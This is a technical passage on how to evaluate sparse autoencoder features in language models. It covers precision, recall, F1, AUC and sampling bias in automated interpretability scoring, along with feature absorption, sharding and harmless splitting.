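Reporting the score and number of features for each frequency range keeps both dead and rare features visible. The table shows an invented dictionary of 10,000 features before and after a change in training. Half of the dense features died, and the rare features became much worse.

| Frequency band | Typical frequency | Features before | Features after | Mean score before | Mean score after |
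|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 0 | 0 | 50 | – | – |
| Rare | 0.005% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Medium | 0.5% | 4,900 | 4,900 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Dense | 30% | 100 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

No band has improved, but the weighted mean rises from 0.34 to 0.39 because the dense features now have less weight. The plain mean over active features falls from 0.60 to 0.40, which reflects the damage to the rare features but does not show where it occurred. Scores reported by band show both changes.

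The bands should have the same fixed limits for every SAE. Percentiles move when features die or become rarer, so the lowest quarter can cover quite different frequencies in different dictionaries. Moving the limits can change a result considerably, as in Jedryszek and Crook's test of whether features that reappear in separately trained SAEs are more likely to match known biological concepts. When they calculated percentiles within each layer, such features in the 60th to 80th percentile band were about 1.45 times as likely as average to match a concept. When they pooled 21 layers before calculating percentiles, the advantage in that band almost vanished.

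Grouping features into bands by how often they fire does not separate rare features from narrow ones, and it can make narrowing look like a general improvement. If a dense feature with a score of 0.10 narrows until it fires rarely and scores 0.80, it moves from a band with a mean of 0.20 to one with a mean of 0.70, and both means rise. The feature counts in each band show that it moved, but not how its recall changed.

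## Precision, recall and the choice of test inputs

Precision and recall measure whether a feature fires on the right inputs, which a count of how often it fires does not. Recall is harder to measure than precision because someone has to find the inputs the feature missed. Search engine designers have faced the same difficulty for decades. A search engine returns a few documents from a large collection, much as a feature fires on a few inputs, and nobody can read the whole collection to find the relevant documents it left out.

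### Measures from search evaluation

Accuracy, the share of items that a system classifies correctly, is a poor measure of search quality. Manning, Raghavan and Schütze explain in *Introduction to Information Retrieval* (2008) that nearly all documents are irrelevant to any given query, so a system that returns nothing classifies nearly all of them correctly. Accuracy is a poor measure of features for the same reason. If 1% of texts mention dogs, a dead feature is 99% accurate as a dog detector, and a feature that catches a tenth of the dog texts without any mistakes is 99.1% accurate.

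Precision and recall avoid this problem because neither of them counts the irrelevant documents that a system correctly leaves out. But each is easy to maximise alone. A system that returns one document it is sure of has a precision of 100%, and a system that returns the whole collection has a recall of 100%. The F-measure, which goes back to van Rijsbergen's work in the 1970s, combines precision *P* and recall *R* so that a high value requires both:

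$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

With β = 1, this is the harmonic mean of the two, known as F1. For a feature with perfect precision and a recall of *r*, it becomes

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

A feature with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, whereas the ordinary average of precision and recall is 0.55. Raising the F-score's β from 1 to 2 gives recall more weight and lowers the result to 0.12.

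Search engines also rank what they return, and a feature's activations rank inputs in the same way. Precision at *k* is the share of relevant items among the first *k*. Average precision takes the precision at the position of each relevant item and divides the sum by the number of relevant items in the whole collection:

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{rel}}} \sum_k P(k)\,\text{rel}(k)$$

Here, rel(*k*) is 1 if the item at position *k* is relevant and 0 otherwise. A relevant item that the system never returns adds nothing to the sum but still counts in $N_{\text{rel}}$, so misses lower the result. The dog feature that activates on a tenth of the dog texts has an average precision of about 0.11, because it ranks those texts first but gives the other nine tenths the same score of zero as every text unrelated to dogs.

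Looking at a feature's top activating examples amounts to measuring precision at *k*. If all of the top 20 texts mention dogs, precision at 20 is perfect, but in a collection with 5,000 dog texts the feature's recall could be as low as 0.4%. Oikarinen and colleagues describe this kind of check, with human raters, as perhaps the most common way to evaluate explanations of neurons. It is popular partly because raters only have to label inputs with high activations. Measuring recall would also require labels for the other inputs, most of which do not contain the concept.

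### Precision-recall curves and ROC curves

Lowering the threshold at which a feature counts as active usually raises recall and lowers precision. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and average precision estimates the area under it (AUPRC). A ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate, the share of concept-free inputs on which the feature is active. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) equals the chance that a random input with the concept activates the feature more strongly than a random input without it, with ties counting half.

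Davis and Goadrich showed in 2006 that, on a fixed set of data, one ROC curve lies above another if and only if the corresponding precision-recall curve does too. But the areas under the two kinds of curve can give very different impressions when the concept is rare. Suppose the concept occurs in 0.1% of texts, and a feature fires equally strongly on all of those and on 1% of the others. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is 0.995, but only 9% of the texts on which the feature fires contain the concept. The mistakes barely lower the AUC because the false positive rate divides them by the huge number of texts without the concept.

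AUC also depends on whether a researcher uses the feature to predict where the concept occurs or uses the concept to predict where the feature fires. Automated interpretability scores measure the second. The table shows both directions for a concept that occurs in 1% of texts and a feature that fires on a tenth of those texts and no others.

| Measure | Feature predicts concept | Concept predicts firing |
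|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.55 | 0.995 |
| AUPRC | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| F1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

When the feature is used to predict the concept, the texts it misses are false negatives, and they make up 90% of all texts with the concept. When the concept is used to predict the feature, the same texts are false positives. They make up only 0.9% of the texts on which the feature does not fire, so they barely lower the AUC.

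### How automated scoring works

The first automated scores, from Bills and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), used simulation. A language model predicted a feature's activation on every token of a text from an explanation of the feature, and the score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. Paulo and colleagues used a simpler task, in which a model uses the explanation only to distinguish texts that activate the feature from texts that do not. They argue that SAE features are zero on nearly all inputs, so predicting whether a feature fires captures most of what there is to predict.

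Their pipeline first records the activations of every feature on 10 million tokens. For each feature, a language model then receives 40 texts of 32 tokens that activate it, with the activating tokens highlighted, and writes an explanation. Explanations based only on the texts with the strongest activations tend to be specific but miss the feature's weaker activations. Using texts drawn from the whole range of activation strengths can produce explanations too broad to be useful.

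A second language model, the judge, then receives the explanation and new texts. In detection scoring, it predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in each text. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the judge predicts whether the feature fires on them. An explanation that names the right words but omits their context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

In July 2024, EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, described how an early version sampled its test texts. For detection, that version drew five activating texts from each tenth of the feature's activation range, 50 in all, and added 20 random texts on which the feature did not fire. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on firing texts and its accuracy on non-firing texts. Across features, the average of the detection and fuzzing scores correlated at 0.61 with simulation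 scores.

EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million features and scoring them with the new tasks would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The lower cost made it practical to score every feature in a dictionary, but on only a few dozen texts each.

### Why random texts hide narrow features

Paulo and colleagues say that detection measures both the precision and the recall of an explanation because it includes non-firing texts. This is true in principle, but a few random texts are very unlikely to include a case that the feature missed.

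Suppose a concept occurs in 1% of all texts, and a feature fires on a tenth of those texts and on no others. The feature then fires on 0.1% of all texts and misses the concept in 0.9%. A random non-firing text therefore contains the concept with a probability of 0.9/99.9, or about 0.9%. In a sample of ten such texts, there is a 91% chance that none contains the concept.

Suppose a judge knows the right concept and recognises it perfectly. On a test of ten firing and ten non-firing texts, it errs only on non-firing texts that contain the concept. The expected number of these is 0.09, so its expected accuracy is 1 − 0.09/20, or about 99.5%. A feature that fired on every case of the concept would score 100%, so missing nine tenths of the cases lowers the score by about half a percentage point.

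In general, if a concept occurs in a share *c* of texts, and a feature with perfect precision has a recall of *r*, the expected balanced accuracy is

$$1 - \frac{c\,(1-r)}{2\,(1-cr)}$$

The loss can never exceed *c*/2, however narrow the feature is.

| Share of texts with the concept | Recall 100% | Recall 50% | Recall 10% | Recall 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 83.3% | 76.3% | 75.1% |
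| 10% | 100% | 97.4% | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| 1% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| F1, for any share | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Balanced accuracy can expose a narrow feature if its concept is common, but most concepts that SAE features are supposed to detect are uncommon. For a concept that appears in 1% of texts, the difference between a detector that catches every instance and one that catches almost none is smaller than the errors any real judge will make.

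EleutherAI acknowledged the weakness, writing that counterexamples sampled at random are "a weak signal for precision". EleutherAI treats the explanation as the predictor, so its "precision" is what this report calls the feature's recall. It also expected the problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become sparser and more specific.

The bias is easy to correct on paper. If a feature fires on a share *p* of all texts, and the judge finds the concept in a share π of the firing test texts and a share *q* of the non-firing ones, then

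$$\text{recall} = \frac{\pi p}{\pi p + (1-p)\,q}$$

This weights the firing and non-firing texts by how common they really are. In the example, *p* is 0.001, π is 1 and *q* is about 0.009, which gives the correct recall of 10%.

*q* is hard to estimate. With ten non-firing texts, *q* will usually come out as 0 and occasionally as 0.1, so the estimated recall is either 100% or 1%. Reducing the standard error of *q* to a tenth of its value would take about 100 missed cases, which means about 11,000 non-firing texts, more than 150 times as many as EleutherAI used in its whole detection test. The judge would also have to be extremely reliable, because if it wrongly found the concept in just 1% of unrelated texts, *q* would double and the estimated recall would fall from 10% to 5%.

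### Why uniform sampling fails too

Drawing all test texts at random would keep firing and non-firing texts in their true proportions, but might include no firing texts for a rare feature. Zhang and Wang describe a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, on about 0.01% of tokens in total. A uniform sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing neither. In such a sample, the explanation "mentions of Socrates" gets perfect accuracy even though it leaves out Los Angeles, because the judge only has to predict that the feature never fires. An unrelated explanation, such as "cake recipes", would score just as well. For a feature that fires on nearly everything, the sample may instead contain no non-firing texts.

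Zhang and Wang direct this criticism at detection scoring. The criticism applies to any test that samples texts uniformly and reports accuracy, but not to the version EleutherAI described, which deliberately includes 50 firing texts. F1 at least makes the problem visible, because it is undefined (zero divided by zero) when the sample has no firing texts and the judge predicts none.

The choice of corpus also affects which features have enough firing texts to test. Paulo and colleagues recorded the activations of a Gemma 2 9B SAE with 131,000 features on 10 million tokens of web text, in 256-token passages. On average, 15% of the features in a layer never fired and 30% fired at most 200 times. With 1,024-token passages, the length used to train the SAE, only 5% never fired. With 256-token passages from the Pile, a collection of text closer to the SAE's training data, 1% never fired. Many features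 that looked dead in the first sample therefore do fire on longer or different texts.

### Testing the measures themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues examined which measures can detect a mismatch between a concept and the inputs that activate a unit. They put the evaluations from 19 earlier studies into one framework, in which every score compares the unit's activations across inputs with labels for whether each input contains the concept. This gave them 18 measures to compare.

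The paper's motivating example is a neuron that fires only on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The table treats the neuron as the detector, so what the paper calls precision is recall here, and vice versa. The last column is intersection over union (IoU), the number of inputs that both contain the concept and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

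| Explanation | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

If a feature fires on all pets and nothing else, the explanations "pet" and "animal" both have perfect precision, even though "animal" is too broad. Recall is also perfect for "pet", but it is equally perfect for "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Only "pet" has a perfect intersection over union (IoU).

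Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. The missing-labels test randomly deletes half of the labels of a unit's correct concept, which imitates an explanation that is too specific. The extra-labels test adds labels to random inputs until the concept is twice as common, which imitates one that is too general. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases. A measure passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units.

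The extra-labels test simulates a narrow feature. After the labels double, a unit that matched its concept perfectly fires on only half of the inputs with the concept and on nothing else, so it has perfect precision but only 50% recall. A measure that fails the test cannot reliably distinguish such a unit from one that fires on every input with the concept.

The team ran both tests on real units from vision and language models and on simulated units that match a concept exactly. The table gives the share of real units for which each measure fell.

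| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | passes |
| AUPRC, concept predicts firing | 95.6% | 99.5% | passes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| AUPRC, unit predicts concept | 99.2% | 95.6% | borderline |
| Weighted pointwise mutual information | 95.9% | 58.8% | borderline |
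| Precision | 98.7% | 0% | fails extra labels |
| Balanced accuracy, concept predicts firing | 98.7% | 53.7% | fails extra labels |
| AUC, concept predicts firing | 95.0% | 59.2% | fails extra labels |
| Pearson correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | fails extra labels |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails missing labels |
| Balanced accuracy, unit predicts concept | 64.2% | 99.5% | fails missing labels |
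| AUC, unit predicts concept | 52.8% | 100.0% | fails missing labels |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | fails missing labels |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails both |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | fails both |
| Spearman correlation, top-and-random | 80.0% | 59.8% | fails both |

AUPRC with the unit as predictor is borderline because it failed the extra-labels test on simulated units that fire on about half of all inputs. Weighted pointwise mutual information, which compares how common the concept is among inputs that activate the unit with how common it is overall, passed only with some settings.

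Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of values, does badly because most inputs neither activate the unit nor contain the concept, and these inputs largely determine the result.

### What happens as firing becomes rarer

Tests on simulated units show why so many measures fail. Oikarinen and colleagues varied how often the units fire and recorded how far each score fell when the number of labels doubled.

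| Fall in score, extra-labels test | Fires on 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AUPRC, concept predicts firing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Balanced accuracy, concept predicts firing | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.0000 |
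| Pearson correlation, top-and-random | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.0002 | 0.0000 |

The extra labels noticeably change every measure in the table for a unit that fires on half of all inputs. For a unit that fires on 0.1%, a typical frequency for an SAE feature, they hardly change accuracy, balanced accuracy or the top-and-random correlation. The falls in balanced accuracy match the earlier formula for balanced test sets because the calculation is the same. EleutherAI also used balanced accuracy for detection.

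In the missing-labels test, the drops in the difference in mean activation and in the AUC that takes the unit as predictor shrink in the same way. The five passing measures drop clearly at every frequency in both tests.

Top-and-random sampling takes half of the test inputs from the unit's strongest activations and half at random. Bills and colleagues introduced it to reduce the compute needed for simulation, and Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 inputs of each kind. Pearson correlation passes both tests when the inputs are a uniform sample, but with top-and-random sampling it fell for only 60% of the real units in the extra-labels test. Oversampling the strongest activations makes the correlation behave more like precision, because few of the test inputs can reveal a missed case. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues (2023) found that explanations with very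 high simulation scores could have fairly low F1 scores.

The bias comes from how researchers use the sample, since weighting the inputs by their true frequency would remove it. But as the calculation of *q* showed, the corrected score would still be very noisy with 25 random inputs.

Adding labels at random only crudely models a broader concept, because real categories are not random. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra-labels test on 1,000 ImageNet classes, replacing each class with the next broader category in the WordNet dictionary. Scores on the five passing measures still fell for over 99% of neurons. Balanced accuracy fell for 65%, compared with 0% when the extra labels were random, so it does better with real categories but still fails the test.

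### How far the five passing measures help

Oikarinen and colleagues point out that passing both tests is necessary for a good measure but not sufficient, so they also compared the measures on units whose meaning they knew, mostly in the final layers of classifiers. They scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate concept and checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. On this comparison, where 1 is perfect, Pearson correlation did best with 0.88, followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84), and F1 and IoU (both 0.81). Precision reached 0.67 and correlation with top-and-random sampling 0.66.

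Cosine similarity is sensitive to constant shifts in activation, even though they do not affect what a neuron detects. When the team added 1 to every activation of one set of neurons, the result for cosine similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the results for the other measures did not change. The team therefore recommends Pearson correlation instead.

All five measures penalise a feature that misses most cases of its concept, but not equally. For a feature with perfect precision and a recall of *r*, IoU is *r*. If the feature is either on or off and the concept is rare, the Pearson correlation is close to √*r*. Such a feature that catches a tenth of the cases therefore has an IoU of 0.10, an F1 of 0.18 and a correlation of about 0.32. A reader used to correlations might consider 0.32 a modest success, although the feature misses 90% of the cases.

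These measures also depend on how the concept is chosen. Suppose a feature fires only on five near-identical photographs of one terrier on a red sofa. Its F1 is close to zero with the explanation "dog", but 1 with the explanation "a brown terrier on a red sofa". This difference is correct as a measure of the explanations, because the longer one describes the feature far better. But a dictionary's average F1 can still be high when every feature is narrow, provided that the explanations are equally narrow. To find out whether a dictionary has a dog detector, a researcher has to decide on "dog" before looking at where the features fire.

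### Ranking activations

Zhang and Wang's ranking test, which they used to compare dominant features with other features, avoids the problem of rare firing in another way. For each feature, they sort the texts on which it fires by activation. They use the 20 strongest to generate an explanation, which the prompt limits to 15 words. In each question, the judge ranks three of the remaining texts, one with high, one with medium and one with low activation. Every feature is tested on the same mix of strong and weak activations, so its score does not depend directly on how often it fires.

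Zhang and Wang compared this with older methods using 80 invented features with known rules. Each rule gives one kind of scene a high activation, another a medium one and a third none. They wrote a correct explanation for each feature and a reversed one, which swaps the high and medium scenes but leaves unchanged which scenes activate the feature at all. Each method then scored both explanations on 18 sets of three scenes.

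The ranking test gave the correct explanation a higher score for all 80 features. Predicting activations on a scale of fixed steps, as in simulation, did so for 67, and the methods that test only whether or where a feature fires did so for at most 22.

The low figure for those older methods is unsurprising. The two explanations make the same predictions about when the feature fires, so a yes-or-no test can separate them only through accidents in how the judge reads the wording. The experiment is good evidence that ranking detects differences in strength, but it does not show that ranking is better at finding explanations that name the wrong concept.

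The ranking test also cannot detect a narrow feature, except by luck. Its questions come from texts on which the feature fired, although Zhang and Wang acknowledge that the low group may include some texts without any activation. If one of those contained the concept, the judge would probably rank it too high and the score would drop, but the procedure does not search for such texts. If a feature fires on only a tenth of the texts that contain a concept, and the concept appears in 1% of all texts, fewer than one question in 100 would include a missed case, even if every low example were a random text on which the feature did not fire.

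*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses a similar test for image features, in which a judge predicts which of two images activates a feature more. It first removes features that are dense, dead or almost dead, and those that respond more strongly to backgrounds, then samples 1,000 of the rest. In some versions, the judge sees the images with the lowest activation as well as those with the highest. The lowest-activation images could reveal that a feature is narrow if they showed the same concept as the top images. But a sparse feature has zero activation on most images, and a random choice among these will rarely show that concept.

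### Searching for the missed cases

Pooling, which Spärck Jones and van Rijsbergen proposed in 1975, is a standard method in search evaluation for estimating recall without reading every document. Several search systems answer the same query, and assessors judge only the documents that at least one system ranked near the top. Documents outside this pool count as irrelevant. A system's recall is then the share of the pool's relevant documents that it returned. The method works because one system often finds relevant documents that another misses.

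Pooling still misses relevant documents that no system found. Zobel (1998) examined its use in the TREC evaluations, a long-running US series of search competitions, and found that the comparisons between systems were reliable but the recall estimates were too high.

The equivalent test for features uses hard negatives, which are non-firing texts chosen because they are close to the concept. Suppose a search for texts about dogs finds ten on which a "dog" feature does not fire, and nine of them mention dogs. A judge given the explanation "dogs" will wrongly expect the feature to fire on those nine. If the test also includes ten firing texts, the judge's accuracy is 11 out of 20, or 55%, compared with 99.5% when the non-firing texts are random. If the feature detected every dog, the non-firing texts from the same search would all be about something else, such as wolves, and a good judge would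 still score close to 100%.

EleutherAI looked for such texts among those that activate similar features, meaning features whose decoder directions point nearly the same way. This suits cases in which one concept is split among several features, because the texts that one of them misses will activate another. EleutherAI left its results in an appendix because the method did not properly account for features that fire together. A text that activates a similar feature may also activate the tested feature, in which case it is not a counterexample. EleutherAI also suggested replacing the activating words with synonyms on which the feature does not fire. If a feature fires on "dog" but not on "hound", the text with "hound" is a case the feature misses.

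Text search is another way to find test inputs. Paulo and colleagues already use explanations as search queries in one of their scores. A small model turns the explanation and each text into vectors, and the score is an AUC that measures how well their similarity separates texts on which the feature fires from texts on which it doesn't. Running the same query over a large corpus and keeping the closest texts on which the feature doesn't fire would produce hard negatives with little extra work. Tian and colleagues mention earlier studies that used explanations to filter datasets for relevant passages, but their own method looks for missed cases in newly written texts.

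Hard negatives are still not standard. EleutherAI's main detection scores used random counterexamples. According to Zhang and Wang, SAEBench also uses them, mixing random texts with texts that activate the feature.

A test built from hard negatives deliberately contains far more missed cases than ordinary text, so its score does not estimate recall. To estimate recall, a researcher could follow pooling more closely by collecting the top results from several search methods, labeling which texts contain the concept, and counting how many of those activate the feature. If 200 texts in the pool contain the concept and the feature fires on 60 of them, its recall within the pool is 30%. True recall could be lower, because features may also miss the texts that are hard for search methods to find.

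Results also depend on how hard the negatives are, so a fair comparison of two SAEs requires testing both on the same texts. Taking the texts from similar features does not guarantee this. A wider dictionary usually has closer neighbours, which makes the test harder and can lower a feature's score even if the feature fires on the same inputs as its counterpart in a smaller dictionary.

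## Measuring the cases that features miss

A search for missed cases usually starts from a written explanation of the feature. If the explanation is too broad, the feature will seem to miss cases that fall outside what it detects. Tian and colleagues avoid this by starting from texts that activate the feature. A language model reads these texts and writes new ones of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

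### Testing features on newly written texts

For each feature, Tian and colleagues collect the 10 examples with the strongest activations and 5 others, chosen with a preference for strong activations. They give these to the language model with the activating tokens marked, and instruct it to write 10 new texts that keep whatever the examples have in common and vary only what differs among them. One feature fires on "watermelon" in texts about an expensive Japanese variety and the state vegetable of Oklahoma. The new texts mention watermelon in a sorbet recipe and as a craving during pregnancy. If the feature fired on 7 of the 10 new texts, its sensitivity would be 0.7.

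The main test used an SAE with 1 million features and an L0 of 107, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 had enough examples and still fired on shortened versions of them. Most of these had high sensitivity, but 82 (6.1%) of the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9 had a sensitivity of at most 0.5, and 23 (1.7%) had a sensitivity of at most 0.2.

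Ten texts give only a rough estimate of a feature's sensitivity. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would fire on five or fewer of ten independent texts 3.3% of the time. If all 1,347 features had this sensitivity, about 44 would score 0.5 or less by chance, but fewer than one would score 0.2 or less. Chance could therefore account for many of the 82 but hardly any of the 23.

The new texts could also be poor imitations. To check, annotators compared 102 texts with a feature's activating examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 new texts that had failed to activate their feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 real activating texts. They rated all 16 texts written for other features as unrelated or weakly related. With so few texts, the true gap between the two rates could be as wide as about 20 points, but even then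 most of the failures would be genuine misses.

A smaller problem is that the relevant word comes too early in some of the new texts. About 30% of the texts have five or fewer tokens before it, and features failed more often on these. Eight features with a score above 0.9 had a sensitivity of zero, and the word's early position may be the reason for three of them.

### Sensitivity, frequency and dictionary width

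The correlation between sensitivity and firing frequency was only −0.06, so a feature's rarity is almost no help in predicting how many similar texts it misses. This is consistent with treating rare and narrow features as distinct. However, the study left out the rarest features, so the correlation could differ among them.

Sensitivity had a correlation of 0.24 with the automated interpretability score, so features with higher scores tended to miss slightly fewer cases in this sample. This is evidence against the idea that high scores come mainly from narrowness, but the correlation is too weak for the score to replace a test of missed cases.

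Wider dictionaries had lower average sensitivity. Across 29 SAEs trained on the same layer, it was 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with 1 million, so the share of similar texts that a typical feature misses roughly doubled, from about 7% to 14%. The decline remained when Tian and colleagues reweighted the features to give every SAE the same distribution of firing frequencies. It also appeared in seven types of smaller SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to scale better.

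Among language-model SAEs of the same width, those with a lower L0 had lower sensitivity. In the vision SAEs described earlier, coherence scores were higher when L0 was lower. If the language-model result also holds for vision SAEs, some of that increase in coherence came from features that miss more cases.

### Absorption

The pressure for sparsity can make a feature miss some of the cases it should detect. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption*, using features for the first letter of a word. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a feature detects tokens that start with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short", where a separate feature for that word fires instead.

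A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on labelled activations) can detect that "short" starts with S, so the model does represent this fact. The "short" feature carries this information in its decoder direction, which contains a component of the "starts with S" direction. This component is about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly on this word. Switching the "short" feature off sharply reduced the model's preference for S when asked for the first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, switching the feature off had little effect.

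They call this feature absorption and prove that it lowers the training loss. Let *g* be the direction of a general concept, such as "starts with S", and *c* the direction of a specific one, such as "short". Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. The specific concept never occurs without the general one, so the activation vector is *g* + *c* for "short" and *g* for other S words. Now let δ, between 0 and 1, be the degree of absorption in an SAE with these weights:

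| Feature | Encoder weights | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General | $g - \delta c$ | $g$ |
| Specific | $c$ | $c + \delta g$ |

On "short", the general feature has an activation of 1 − δ and the specific feature an activation of 1. The reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,g + (c + \delta g) = g + c$$

which is perfect for every δ. If "short" has frequency $q_c$ and other S words have frequency $q_o$, the average total activation, which the sparsity penalty charges for, is

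$$q_c(2-\delta) + q_o$$

This falls steadily as δ rises, so training favours full absorption. In the proof, the specific feature's decoder direction can grow longer. Many SAEs fix its length at 1. With that constraint, the total activation on "short" falls from 2 to about 1.41 instead of to 1, so training still favours absorption.

At δ = 1, the general feature does not fire on "short". Its precision is still perfect, but its recall is $q_o/(q_o + q_c)$. A small experiment used four artificial concepts. The general concept was present in 25% of samples, and the specific one in 5%, all of which also contained the general one. The SAE learned the absorbed solution, which implies a recall of 80% for the general feature. When the four concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four.

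Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the general concept varied, the general feature still fired alongside the specific one, but with an activation of 0.22 instead of 1.00. It did not fire when the general concept was weaker than usual. Whether a weak activation counts as a miss depends on the threshold for treating the feature as active.

Each further word that gets its own feature can remove more cases from the general one. If fully absorbed words make up 60% of all occurrences of S words, the "starts with S" feature will have a recall of 40%. Its precision and the SAE's reconstruction need not get worse. The sensitivity test finds this gap only if the language model happens to use the absorbed words in the texts it writes. If one new text in 20 contains such a word, the expected sensitivity is still 0.95.

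### Measuring absorption

Chanin and colleagues define the absorption rate over the cases that a probe classifies correctly. It is the share of those cases in which the main features for a letter are inactive and another feature takes their place. That feature counts as a replacement only if it points partly along the probe's direction and switching it off affects the model's answer clearly more than switching off any other feature.

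*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* gives a simplified example of the related absorption score in SAEBench. If the main feature fires on 7 of 10 S words and other features cover the remaining three, recall is 70% and absorption is 30%. By the same reasoning, if other features covered only two of the three, recall would still be 70% but absorption would be 20%. Absorption is therefore the share of words that the main feature misses and other features cover.

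Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, at higher rates in SAEs that were wider or had a lower L0. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it ignores cases in which several features together replace the main one or the main feature still fires weakly. The measure also fails in the last third of Gemma 2 2B, where the model has already moved the first-letter information to a later token.

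In the same study, SAEs with a low L0 tended to learn first-letter features with high precision and low recall, while those with a high L0 tended to show the reverse. The average F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. No SAE matched the probes at any L0. The sparsest of these SAEs would score highest on purity, although their features miss the most cases.

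### Sharding

Feature sharding also divides a concept among several features, which have similar decoder directions but different encoder weights. For example, an SAE might have one feature for colour in the subject of a sentence and another for colour in the object, so neither detects colour in general. Zhang and Wang found sharding in the pair of features for "the" and for possessives.

The pair comes from an SAE for the small language model Pythia 160M. In 192 passages from Wikipedia, the feature for "the" fired on 316 tokens and the one for possessives on 57. Both fired on 7 of these, so at least one fired on 366 tokens. If all 366 are cases of a single concept, the feature for "the" has a recall of 86% and the one for possessives a recall of 16%.

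To test whether the two features have the same effect, Zhang and Wang used 18 unfinished phrases, such as "The campaign's central", in which neither feature was active on the last token. They added the same amount of each feature's decoder direction to the model's activations and measured the change in the logit of "aim", the model's raw score for that next word. The logit rose by an average of 0.56 for the first direction and 0.61 for the second. These increases multiply the probability of "aim", relative to that of a word whose logit did not change, by about 1.7 and 1.8. Together, the two directions raised the logit by an average of 0.47 more than two control directions did.

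This shows that the features overlap in what they do, but not that they are interchangeable. Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, or an angle of about 42 degrees. The test also covers only one next word, which Zhang and Wang chose after exploratory work. Articles and possessives are real grammatical classes, so an SAE could reasonably have a feature for each.

Other pairs show the same pattern. Among pairs with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7, 21.5% fired at largely separate positions. Separate firing alone means little, since it occurred in 80% of comparable pairs with dissimilar decoder directions. When the definition also required different encoder weights, 2.6% to 3.8% of pairs with similar decoder directions qualified, depending on L0.

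Even the stricter definition cannot always distinguish sharding from absorption. In the proof above, full absorption gives the general feature the decoder direction *g* and the specific one *g* + *c*, which have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Their encoder weights have a similarity of −0.71, and the two features never fire together. The pair would therefore count as sharded, although one feature detects a word and the other a letter.

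### Splitting into real subconcepts

Splitting a concept across several features can also be harmless. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lower-case l. Neither has high recall for "starts with L", but each detects a category that people recognise, and anyone who wants the general concept can combine them. To find such splits, they trained a classifier on the best single feature for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. If adding another feature raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted that feature as part of a split.

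| Pattern | Example | Recall for the general concept | Which cases does each feature cover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless splitting | Capital L and lower-case l | Low for each, high together | Two natural categories |
| Absorption | "Starts with S" and "short" | Reduced by each absorbed word | One category with arbitrary exceptions |
| Sharding | Colour in subjects and in objects | Low for each, high together | One concept, divided by unrelated context |

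Low recall for a general concept is therefore not enough to call a feature defective. Measuring the recall of the whole group of features helps, as does checking whether a simple rule predicts which one fires. For the two L features, the rule is capitalisation. With absorption, a group may need a separate feature for each absorbed word to reach high recall, and the explanation "short" leaves out that the feature for that word also stands for its first letter.

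Some apparent shards are harmless splits. Zhang and Wang had a language model examine pairs of features that have similar decoder directions but fire separately, without telling it which pairs were controls. It consistently described 15.8% of the non-control pairs as subclasses of a common category, compared with 3.3% of controls. In one pair, one feature fires on "they" and the other on "he" and "she", an ordinary distinction between plural and singular. The examples did not give enough information to judge about half of the pairs, so the share of harmless splits is uncertain.

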